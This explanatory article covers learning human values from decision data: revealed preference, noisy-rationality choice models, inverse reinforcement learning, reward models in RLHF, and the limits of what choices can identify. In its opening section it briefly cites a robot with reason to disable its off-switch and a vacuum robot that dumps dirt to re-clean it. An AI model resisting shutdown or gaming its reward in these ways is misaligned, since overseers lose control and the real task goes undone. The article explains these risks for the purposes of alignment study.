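# Learning Human Values from Decision Data: How It Works, What It Assumes, and What Sparse Data Cannot Show

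## The proposal to learn human values from decisions

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what people want. An algorithm estimates the system's objective from decision data, which are records of what people chose and, where known, what else they could have chosen. The system then acts on this estimate instead of an objective written out by a programmer. Economists have inferred people's wants from their purchases since the 1930s, and computer scientists posed the same problem for machines in 1998. Since 2022, companies have used a version of the method to help turn raw language models into usable assistants.

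### The trouble with hand-written objectives

Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) makes the best-known case for the approach. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, starts with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. This works for Go, where the rules determine who has won. Russell thinks there is very little chance of stating an objective completely and correctly outside such artificial settings.

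Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of why rewards are hard to specify by hand. A car has to merge onto a congested freeway. The programmer awards it +1 for any action near the junction that brings its speed closer to that of the traffic, and −1 for any action that does the opposite. The car will slow down to match the traffic, but it gets no reward for keeping a safe distance behind the car in front or for not cutting in just ahead of the car behind. The programmer has to add a term for each omission and balance it against the existing terms. Arora and Doshi grant that a rough specification is good enough in many domains, but in others it takes a lot of trial and error to get the reward right.

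Trial and error is tolerable with a merging car in a simulator, but Russell worries about giving a very capable machine an incomplete objective, because a better optimizer is also better at exploiting what the objective left out. In a standard textbook example, a vacuum robot earns a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* adds an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

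This is an argument from plausibility, since nobody has proved that people cannot write a good enough objective. Even if they can't, another source might not do better, so Russell needs a second claim, that human behaviour contains the information the programmer failed to write down. His reason is that people "know" what they want roughly as they know the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut". They act on it reliably but could not state the rule. There is also a great deal of behaviour to learn from, including the whole written and filmed record of what people do and how others react. Russell counts requests, permissions, inaction, artifacts and even social structures as evidence.

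Russell's proposal has three parts. The machine's only purpose is to realize human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. The machine should learn people's values without adopting them as its own. For example, a robot that watches its owner every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. Russell does not have one official list of values in mind. In a reply quoted in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that nobody he knows in alignment believes in a single universal set to put into the machine.

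Russell also names the main difficulty, which is that people's actions do not always serve their goals. The loser of a chess game chose the moves that led to the loss, and a machine that assumed every move served the player's goal would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Behaviour is therefore evidence about values only when combined with some account of how people make mistakes.

### The basic terms

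A woman can cycle to work or catch the bus, and on dry days she would rather cycle. This is a *preference*, a ranking of one option above another. A *utility function* expresses such rankings by giving higher numbers to the options she prefers. It might give 5 to cycling in dry weather, 3 to the bus and 1 to cycling in the rain.

Her trip also unfolds in steps, which researchers describe with a *reward function* that gives a number to each action in each situation. Climbing the hill has a negative reward for her, and riding along the river has a positive one. How good it is to set out by bicycle then depends on everything that follows. Russell illustrates the difference between reward and utility with a person in a garden. Smelling a rose brings a small immediate reward, though not after many times in a row. The utility of being in the garden depends on all the rewards still to come, so it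 matters whether the person is about to get married or start a long prison sentence.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each possible action. Hers might be "cycle if it's dry, otherwise take the bus".

The last term, *choice model*, matters most. It is an assumption about how a person's values turn into choices, including mistaken ones. Under the simplest one, she always picks the option with the highest utility. Under another, noisy rationality, she picks better options more often than worse ones and makes more mistakes when the options are close. The same choice can therefore lead to different conclusions about her values, depending on the model. If she takes the bus on a dry Tuesday, she must have preferred the bus that day under the first model, but under the second she may have just misread the forecast.

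In ordinary speech, preferences and values differ. A preference can be trivial and passing, like tea over coffee. A value such as honesty or loyalty is more general and lasts longer, and people cite their values as reasons and often fail to live up to them. The technical literature tends not to distinguish the two. Russell, for example, writes of learning human "values" in one essay and "preferences" in the other. People disagree about whether preferences can stand in for values. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that "value" also has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and error to collect reward. There it means a numerical estimate of future reward and has no moral content.

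### Three kinds of decision data

Decision data come from watching people, from experiments, and from asking for judgments.

The first kind is observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application of such data that they know of. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting model had 360 million parameters, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The travellers made these choices on real trips and bore the consequences. But a trip record doesn't show which other routes the traveller knew about.

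Experiments solve this problem because the researcher knows exactly which options were available and can vary one feature at a time. For example, an experimenter might offer a volunteer either $40 for certain or a coin toss for $100, then change the amounts and ask again. But the setting is artificial, and the stakes are usually small.

The third kind, a judgment between two outputs, matters most for language models. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and compared the results. The poems can't be checked against a correct answer, as a president's name can, so developers ask people which is better. A rater picks the poem that seems better but, unlike the driver or the volunteer, seldom has to live with the choice.

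### Why infer values when a system could copy behaviour

If the aim is a machine that behaves well, it might seem simpler to have it imitate people who behave well than to have it learn their values. Imitation learning does this by fitting a policy directly to recorded actions, without assuming that those actions were good.

One reason to do more than copy a person's policy is that circumstances change. If the commuter's city opens a tram line, a copy of her old policy won't cover trams, but an estimate of how much she minds hills, rain and waiting allows at least a reasonable guess about whether she would take one, provided the tram differs from the bus in ways her earlier choices reflect. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue more generally that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while a reward function carries over and may only need to be extended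 to the new situations.

Economists use the same reasoning to study laws that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that researchers could not predict the effect of a cut from past patterns. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what Danes want from their cars and computed how they would behave under other tax rates. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. These results depend on the assumption that the estimated preferences still hold at tax rates Danes have not faced.

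The other reason is to do better than the person who supplied the data. Programs that play chess against themselves have surpassed the best human players because the reward is known (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). With a good estimate of the reward in another task, a machine could search for better ways of doing that task too. In an early success, researchers estimated an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight from recorded data, then used reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

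However, if the algorithm assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, no policy can score higher than the demonstrator's under the same conditions. To surpass people, a system has to treat some of what they do as mistakes, which brings back the chess problem. Having people compare outputs partly avoids this. The essay *What is narrow value learning?*, from an online alignment forum, notes that a supervisor can often tell whether a performance is good even if she couldn't give it herself.

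### One task or every situation

That essay also distinguishes two goals. *Narrow value learning* aims to produce the behaviour people want within a limited domain, without any guarantee about unfamiliar circumstances. *Ambitious value learning* aims to learn the criteria people use to judge whether a situation is good, so that a machine could apply them to situations nobody has met. Learning what food someone likes is at the narrow end of this range, while a system that worked out a person's life goals and helped achieve them over decades would be far towards the ambitious end.

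The ambitious version is harder partly because people may not yet have formed criteria for judging a really new situation. In that case, no amount of data on their past decisions would reveal those criteria. According to the essay, nearly all research on learning preferences, including most work on inferring reward functions, has narrow aims. Early algorithms tried to match the demonstrator rather than exceed them.

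The Google Maps result is an impressive success at narrow learning, but it is little evidence that the same method would recover what people would want from, say, a technology that changes how they live. Russell's argument concerns machines far more capable than people, so it requires something close to the ambitious version.

### From shopping baskets to chatbots

The idea of learning values from decisions is older than AI. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases alone, without any claims about inner satisfaction. If a shopper buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, the purchase reveals a preference for A. Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s allowed for choices that look partly random to an observer, and in 1987 John Rust (of Rawat and Rust) extended the method to decisions that unfold over time.

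Computer scientists came to the problem separately. Russell (1998) posed it as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. IRL infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Russell's interest was partly scientific, since models of what drives humans and animals are hard to specify by hand. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell derived three IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well. Pieter Abbeel and Ng then applied IRL to learning from experts in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), using driving as their example of a task whose competing aims are hard to put into a formula.

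In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues took the step towards today's chatbots by training simulated robots and game-playing systems on human comparisons. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied this kind of training to language models at production scale. The historical link between IRL and this work is weaker than it looks in hindsight, though. Lambert observes that papers on training with human comparisons rarely mention IRL, even though learning a reward function from behaviour is closely related to learning one from comparisons.

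### What trains the leading models in 2026

A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it a generator of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using human comparisons of outputs. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rank pairs of outputs, and a reward model, itself a neural network, learns to predict the rankings. Further training then moves the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

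According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, though they are not very open about what they do. The main alternative is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, and then an AI evaluator, rather than a human rater, chooses between pairs of answers. Developers can use both approaches. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says the goal of post-training is an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution. It also mentions crowd workers who help improve the models through "preference selection" and other tasks. How much each approach contributes is not public. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release, lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose.

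Developers have also replaced some human comparisons with methods that don't need a person to judge each answer. When software can check the result, as in mathematics and code, they can reward correct answers directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes such rewards as cheaper and less subjective. For answers that can't be checked, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names comparisons and rubrics (written lists of grading criteria) as the two dominant sources of training signal. It cites work in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models.

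Using a constitution or rubric is in part a return to writing the objective by hand, but in prose. Russell's objection applies less to prose than to a scoring formula, because a language model can fill the gaps in an instruction like "be honest" with some sense of what people mean by it. The model learned that sense from a very large amount of human writing, so human behaviour is still a source of the values even when no rater compares two answers.

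AI feedback also leaves the original estimation problem in place. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains that AI feedback replaces the probability that a human would prefer one answer with the probability that an AI judge does. Any bias or overconfidence in the judge passes into the training objective. The review cites recent work that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of high-quality human data and derives guarantees for when the human preferences can still be recovered.

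## How a utility function is estimated from choices

A utility function assigns a number to each option. To estimate it from recorded choices, the analyst assumes a choice model and looks for the numbers that best fit those choices under the model. Economists first worked this out for people who make no errors.

### When a utility function exists at all

A utility function assigns each option a number, so it can only represent preferences that rank the options in a single order, with ties allowed. *Completeness* means that for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) states the basic theorem that, with finitely many options, a utility function exists exactly when the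 preferences are complete and transitive. If someone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. If the preferences meet both conditions, we can score each option by counting the options it is at least as good as.

People may not meet either condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes someone who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. For transitivity, it describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a person may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains.

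The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She then has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she keeps paying however much she has lost. It also describes how a rational person should choose, so it is weak evidence about how people do choose.

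The theorem establishes only the order of the commuter's preferences, so her utilities of 5 for a dry ride, 3 for the bus and 1 for a wet ride could just as well be 100, 3 and 2. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used choices between lotteries to make the sizes of the gaps meaningful. If the commuter is indifferent between the bus for certain and a coin toss between a dry ride and a wet one, the utility of the bus must be halfway between the utilities of the two rides.

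An analyst sees choices rather than preferences, so economists restated the conditions in terms of choices. One of them, property α, requires that an option chosen from a set is also chosen from any subset that contains it. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a dinner guest named Erna takes an apple for dessert when the fruit basket also holds an orange, but politely takes nothing when the apple is the only fruit left.

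Dean points out that the textbook result assumes we observe a choice from every possible set of options. With 20 options, there are 1,048,575 such sets. Observing a choice from every pair and every triple is enough, but that is still 1,330 sets. With fewer sets, the textbook conditions can hold even though no ranking fits the choices. For example, someone who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A does not violate property α, because none of these pairs contains another.

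The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) can be applied to any set of recorded choices. Suppose that cheese costs £2 and bread £1, and a shopper buys four cheeses and one loaf for £9. One cheese and four loaves would have cost only £6, so her purchase reveals that she strictly prefers the basket with more cheese. The next week the prices swap, and she buys one cheese and four loaves for £9, when the earlier basket would have cost £6. Her purchases now reveal a strict preference for each basket over the other. GARP rules out such loops, including longer ones that involve many baskets.

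Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that nothing more is needed. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function explains all of them. The proof also gives a recipe for building one. For each purchase t, we look for a utility level u(t) and a positive number λ(t), the worth of an extra pound at that moment, such that every other purchase s satisfies

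u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (extra cost of basket s over basket t, at the prices of purchase t).

The inequality means that another basket can be better than the one she bought only if it cost more, and by no more than the extra money was worth to her. A standard linear program can find numbers that satisfy the inequality or show that none exist. To get the utility of a new basket, we calculate the right-hand side for every recorded purchase and take the smallest result.

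Even Afriat's theorem relies on an assumption beyond the data, that there is always some slightly different basket the shopper would like better. Without this assumption, Dziewulski and colleagues note, a constant utility function explains any purchases, because a person who is indifferent between all baskets might buy any of them. And when the data pass the test, many different utility functions fit them, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out.

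The shopper above fails the test. Afriat later proposed grading such failures by how far we would have to shrink the shopper's budgets before the contradiction disappears. Hers would have to shrink to two-thirds, since the rejected basket cost £6 out of £9 each time. This measures how inconsistent she was, but not whether she likes cheese more than bread. To estimate that, we need a model in which people sometimes pick the worse option.

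### Adding noise

Noisy rationality is the usual choice. The probability of choosing option A from a set of options is

P(A) = exp(β × u(A)) / sum of exp(β × u(x)) over all options x in the set.

The exponential turns every utility into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow utility. At β = 0, utility has no effect, and the commuter cycles 50% of the time. On a dry day, she cycles 73% of the time if β = 0.5, 88% if β = 1, and 99.75% if β = 3.

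The formula follows from an assumption about where the noise comes from. Each time she chooses, a random amount, positive or negative, is added to each option's utility, and she picks the option with the highest total. If these amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, her choice probabilities follow the formula exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the short proof. Other bell-shaped distributions, such as the normal, are just as plausible, but normally distributed amounts lead to choice probabilities without a simple formula. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the Gumbel assumption is restrictive and is used in large part for convenience.

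With only two options, the formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(A) − u(B)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between the utilities, so we can calculate that difference from the probability. The difference multiplied by β equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

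### From eight choices in ten to a number

Suppose a person chooses between A and B ten times and picks A eight times. If her choices contain no noise, either she is indifferent and the 8–2 split means nothing, or her preferences kept changing. Once we allow for noise, we can estimate the utility gap between A and B by finding the value that makes this record most probable. This method is called *maximum likelihood* and is the standard way to fit such models.

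With β = 1 and a gap of 0, each choice would be a coin toss, and this exact sequence of choices would have a probability of 0.10%. With a gap of 3 in A's favor, two picks of B would be surprising, and the sequence would have a probability of 0.15%. The probability is highest, at 0.67%, when the predicted probability of A equals the observed frequency of 0.8. The estimated gap is therefore ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, though ten choices leave a wide margin of error.

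The errors make the size of the gap measurable. If she never made errors, we would learn only that A is better than B. Because she picks B in two cases out of ten, we can tell that A is better by a moderate amount, if the noise has the assumed form. The unit is still a convention, because the data fix only β times the gap. Setting β = 2 would give a gap of 0.69 and fit equally well.

Suppose that B's utility also exceeds C's by 1.39, so A's exceeds C's by 2.77. The odds multiply, 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the model predicts that she will choose A over C in 16 cases out of 17, or 94% of the time, although nobody has asked her to compare them. Transitivity alone would lead us to expect her to prefer A, but we need the noise model to predict how often she will choose it. A limited set of comparisons can therefore rank a much larger set of options, but the 94% figure depends as much on the assumed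 shape of the noise as on her choices.

### From options to features

Estimating a separate number for each option is hopeless when there are millions of options or when new ones keep turning up. The usual remedy is to describe options by their features and to treat utility as a weighted sum:

u(x) = w₁ × feature₁(x) + w₂ × feature₂(x) + …

Suppose the features of the commuter's cycle routes are minutes and hills, and the best-fitting weights are −0.1 per minute and −0.6 per hill. A flat route of 25 minutes then has a utility of −2.5, and a route of 15 minutes with one hill has −2.1, so with β = 1 she takes the hilly route 60% of the time. The ratio of the weights is often the most useful result. Here, one hill is as bad for her as six extra minutes, whatever the value of β, because changing β rescales both weights equally.

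To fit the weights, a computer starts with a guess, calculates how probable the recorded choices are under it, and adjusts the weights to make those choices more probable. The adjustment for each feature is its total over the routes she chose minus the total the model predicted. If she climbed fewer hills than predicted, the weight on hills becomes more negative. The process stops when the totals match. Because the utility function is a weighted sum, no other weights would then make the recorded choices more probable.

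Developers estimate a reward model for a language model in the same way, but with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The network takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score, so developers don't have to list the features that make an answer good. They put the scores of two answers into the Bradley-Terry formula, usually with β = 1, and train the network so that the formula gives the raters' choices a high probability.

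Suppose the network gives a score of 1.2 to the answer the rater preferred and 0.7 to the other. The gap of 0.5 means the model assigns the rater's choice a 62% chance. The penalty for this pair is −ln 0.62 = 0.47, and training widens the gap a little. If the scores were reversed, the rater's choice would have only a 38% chance. The penalty would be 0.97, and training would adjust the scores more strongly, in proportion to 0.62 rather than 0.38.

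Raters seldom see the same pair ten times, so the data often contain no frequency such as 8 in 10. The network has to estimate the frequency from similar pairs, and the estimate is only as good as the way the network measures similarity. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that even a good reward model reduces many different qualities of a text to one number. An answer that is kind but wrong may get the same score as one that is right but rude.

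### Behaviour that unfolds over time

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a utility function from actions that, unlike a rater's single choice between two texts, affect which options come next. A driver who turns left may like that street or may want to reach the streets it leads to, so IRL has to separate how pleasant the street is from what she expects to follow. This requires a model of how actions lead from one situation to the next, in addition to the recorded actions.

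The early algorithms of Ng and Russell search for the reward function under which the expert's behaviour collects more total reward than every alternative policy, by as large a margin as possible. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2006 refinement required a larger margin over policies that differ more from the expert's, since those should be clearly worse.

The plain margin method has trouble when the expert is inconsistent. Suppose a cyclist takes the river route eight times in ten and the hill route twice. Under any reward function, her average reward is a weighted average of the two routes' rewards, so always taking the better route does at least as well. The most the method can achieve is a tie, by giving both routes the same reward, and this discards the information in the 8–2 split. Brian Ziebart and colleagues made a similar objection in 2010, arguing that real demonstrations are noisy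 and sometimes poor, and that the features always miss something the expert cared about.

Their alternative was maximum-entropy IRL. It starts from the matching condition in the example of the commuter's hills, that the learned policy should, on average, accumulate the same feature totals as the recorded behaviour. Many policies meet this condition, so the method picks the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of randomness that is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The aim is to assume nothing about the person beyond what the totals require.

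The solution to this problem turns out to be noisy rationality again, with long-run values in place of utilities. Three equations define it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) × ln[sum of exp(β × Q(s, a)) over all actions a]

P(a in s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and s′ is the situation that follows. r(s, a) is the immediate reward from the action, typically a weighted sum of features. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and continuing to choose in the same noisy way afterwards. V(s) is the value of being in situation s before choosing an action. In the first equation, "expected" means an average over the situations that might come next.

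Putting the second equation into the first gives the *soft Bellman equation*. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the value of the best available action. The soft version replaces this maximum with a smooth approximation. With β = 1 and two actions worth 5 and 3, V is 5.13. With two actions worth 5 each, it is 5.69. A second good option adds value because on some days it will suit the person better. Kang shows that with β = 1, V exceeds the value of the best action by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. He also shows that the equation has exactly one solution, and that repeated substitution converges to it from any starting point.

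The algorithm then goes round a loop:

1. Guess the reward weights and solve the soft Bellman equation for Q and V, which gives a policy.
2. Follow that policy through the environment and add up the features it is expected to accumulate.
3. Raise the weight of any feature that people accumulated more of than the policy does, lower the weight of any they accumulated less of, and start again until the totals match.

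Matching the totals is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the recorded actions, so this is still the 8-in-10 calculation, with a planning problem inside it. Rawat and Rust report that, in an early test, Ziebart and colleagues fitted a version of the model to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back. This is good evidence that the model predicts routes, but weaker evidence about the drivers' values, since a different reward function might have predicted the same routes.

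The classic algorithm needs a list of all possible situations and the probabilities of moving between them, and it solves the planning problem again for every new guess at the utility function. Later methods replace the list with neural networks and estimate the feature totals from samples.

### The same model in econometrics

Economists had reached these equations about two decades earlier. Rust's 1987 paper studied a maintenance manager who decided each month whether to keep a city bus running or replace its engine. Putting off the replacement saves money now but raises the risk of a breakdown. Rust assumed that the manager planned ahead and always made the best choice given everything he knew, including things that didn't appear in the records. These unrecorded factors look like noise to an outside observer, and if that noise follows a Gumbel distribution, Rust's assumptions lead to the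 soft Bellman equation.

Kang proves that these *dynamic discrete choice* models and maximum-entropy IRL are the same model when their noise settings match. A given reward function then produces the same values, policy and distribution of behaviour in both. Rust's estimation method also has the same structure as the three steps above, searching over reward weights in an outer loop and solving the planning problem in an inner one.

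The economists V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published a shortcut in 1993. The differences between the values of actions can be estimated from choice frequencies, so an analyst can estimate those frequencies first and avoid solving the planning problem for every guess at the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this approach by training an ordinary classifier to predict people's actions, then recovering the reward by solving a linear equation with standard regression tools. The analyst has to fix part of the reward in advance, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero.

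The two fields still disagree about what the noise is. In Rust's model, the manager makes no mistakes, and a surprising choice has a good reason that the analyst can't see. In maximum-entropy IRL, the person acts as if they valued randomness for its own sake, though Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. Others treat the noise as error. Because the equations are identical, records of behaviour can't show which interpretation is right, but the interpretation affects how a machine should act on the estimate. If the two picks of B in ten were slips, a helpful assistant should always offer A, but if B really was better on those two days, it should ask.

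Economists have the stronger record of testing such models on changes absent from the data. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) fitted one to families in the control group of a Mexican experiment with school subsidies. According to Rawat and Rust, the model accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is a harder test than predicting more of the same behaviour, because a model that only reproduced the families' habits would have been unlikely to pass.

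### What the estimate takes for granted

All these methods, from the ten choices to the reward model, rest on assumptions that the fitting procedure doesn't check:

- Preferences are stable while the data come in. The 8-in-10 calculation treats the ten choices as repeated draws from one set of preferences. If the person liked A for the first eight days and then went off it, the estimate describes her at no point in time. Lambert gives the example of raters whose preferences shift as they label one example after another, while the model treats their answers as independent.

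- The analyst knows which options the person considered. The sum in the noisy-rationality formula runs over all of them, so leaving some out or adding some changes the estimate. Dean imagines buying a bottle in a large wine shop. It is almost certainly not his favourite wine in the shop, because he hasn't looked at every shelf. Raters who compare two texts are in a better position, since both are in front of them.

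- The analyst knows what the person believed. A driver may take a slow road because she likes it or because she thinks it is fast. Most models assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust warn that newer methods that never model beliefs explicitly still make this assumption. The inference can run the other way when the reward is known. One study of professional tennis took it for granted that servers want to win and used their serves to estimate what they believed about their chances.

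- The odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. This is *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, and it follows directly from the formula, because the sum cancels when we divide P(A) by P(B). The standard counterexample is about buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half. The company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The formula keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at 1 to 1 and gives the red bus the same share, so each gets a third. But nobody gives up driving because of a new coat of paint. We would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to split the rest. The formula fails because it gives each bus its own independent noise, when whatever puts her off one bus on a given morning puts her off the other as well. Comparisons of texts have a similar problem. Suppose that raters are evenly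 split between two poems, and 99% of them prefer the first poem with a typo corrected to the same poem with the typo. The model then predicts that 99% will prefer the corrected poem to the second one, although the typo had little to do with their taste in poems.

- Errors are random and not systematic. In the formula, mistakes become rarer as the gap between options grows, and the option people choose more often is always the better one. If a form lists A first and hurried people tick the first box eight times in ten, the estimate is the same 1.39 in favour of A as if they had read both options and liked A more.

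## What choices leave undetermined even with unlimited data

Suppose we have watched someone long enough to know her whole policy, meaning the probability that she takes each action in each situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that we could learn these probabilities by counting, because the share of times she takes an action in a situation converges to its probability if every situation keeps coming up. After that, more watching teaches us nothing, because we can already predict her as well as anyone could.

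A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of this kind would determine it uniquely. Her reward function is not identifiable, even if she fits the noisy rationality model perfectly, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy. If we also don't know how rational she is, her policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

### Strong preferences or steady choices

As the ten choices between A and B showed, the data determine only the product of β and the utility gap. For a commuter who cycles on 88% of dry days, that product is 2. Her utility gap could be 2 with a β of 1. It could also be 20 with a β of 0.1, which would mean she cares a great deal about cycling but chooses erratically, or 0.2 with a β of 10, which would mean she hardly minds but acts on the slightest preference. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where an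 observer can't tell a very rational player with little at stake from an erratic one with a lot at stake.

This does no harm in decisions about one person, because multiplying all her utilities by ten doesn't change how she ranks options or lotteries. It matters when we weigh one person's preferences against another's. Suppose a town can afford a cycle path or a bus shelter, but not both, and the commuter's neighbour takes the bus on 88% of dry days. Their travel records are consistent with two possibilities. If the two have the same β, their preferences are equally strong. If his β is a tenth of hers, his preference is ten times as strong, and the town should build the shelter.

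Developers who train reward models usually settle the matter by convention. The standard approach, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. An inattentive rater then looks like someone who barely prefers one answer to the other, and her ratings pull the estimated reward gaps towards zero. The paper proposes adjusting β so that less trustworthy ratings count for less, but this requires a prior view of which ratings bias has distorted.

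### Different rewards, same behaviour

Behaviour that unfolds over time leaves more open, even when we know β. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each situation. Researchers call it a *potential*, and its values can be completely arbitrary. Now replace the reward function r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E means an average over the situations the action might lead to, and the other symbols are those of the soft Bellman equation. This change, known as *potential shaping*, gives the person a bonus for arriving in a situation and charges her for leaving it. After discounting, the bonus and the charge cancel, whatever route she takes. All that remains is −Φ(s) for the situation she started from. Since this is the same for every action open to her there, it can't affect her choice.

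For example, suppose there are two states and γ = 0.9. In state 1, a person can stay for a reward of 0, or go to state 2 for a reward of 1. Once in state 2, she remains there forever and receives a reward of 0 at each step. If Φ is 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, the reward for staying in state 1 is still 0, but the reward for going becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 10. Each step in state 2 then has a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and these rewards have a discounted sum of −10. The total value of going is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = 1, as before. The value of waiting one step before going is also unchanged, at 0.9.

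With the original rewards, she gets a small pleasure from the trip and then feels neither good nor bad. With the shaped rewards, the trip is ten times as good, but she is mildly miserable forever after. Her choices can't show which rewards are true as long as her options stay the same. But suppose an assistant could open a way back from state 2 to state 1, and using it would give her a reward of −5. She shouldn't use it if the original rewards are true, because state 2 does her no harm and another trip would give her only 1, but she should use it at once if the shaped rewards are true.

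If there are 1,000 situations with four actions each, a reward function consists of 4,000 numbers. The policy gives only 3,000 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. As Cao and colleagues explain, this leaves one free number per situation, which is the value of Φ there. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that essentially nothing else is undetermined once we know how the environment works and how much the person discounts the future.

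That result applies when rewards depend only on the situation and the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that the ambiguity is larger if rewards can also depend on how the action turns out. For example, suppose one bet on a fair coin pays 2 whatever happens, another pays 4 on heads and 0 on tails, and a third pays 104 on heads and −100 on tails. All three are worth 2 on average, so someone who maximizes expected reward treats them alike. Replacing the coin with one that lands heads nine times in ten makes the bets worth 2, 3.6 and 83.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the consequences of an action change like this, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected reward.

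This ambiguity doesn't affect which policy is best while the environment stays the same, because every reward function that fits noisily rational behaviour in an environment has the same best policy there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* adds that the difference in value between any two policies is also the same under all of these functions. A delivery company that wants better routes through today's streets can therefore use whichever one its algorithm finds. It needs the true rewards to predict what drivers would do after the street plan changes, or to explain why they drive as they do. But coping with new circumstances was a main reason for estimating rewards instead of copying behaviour.

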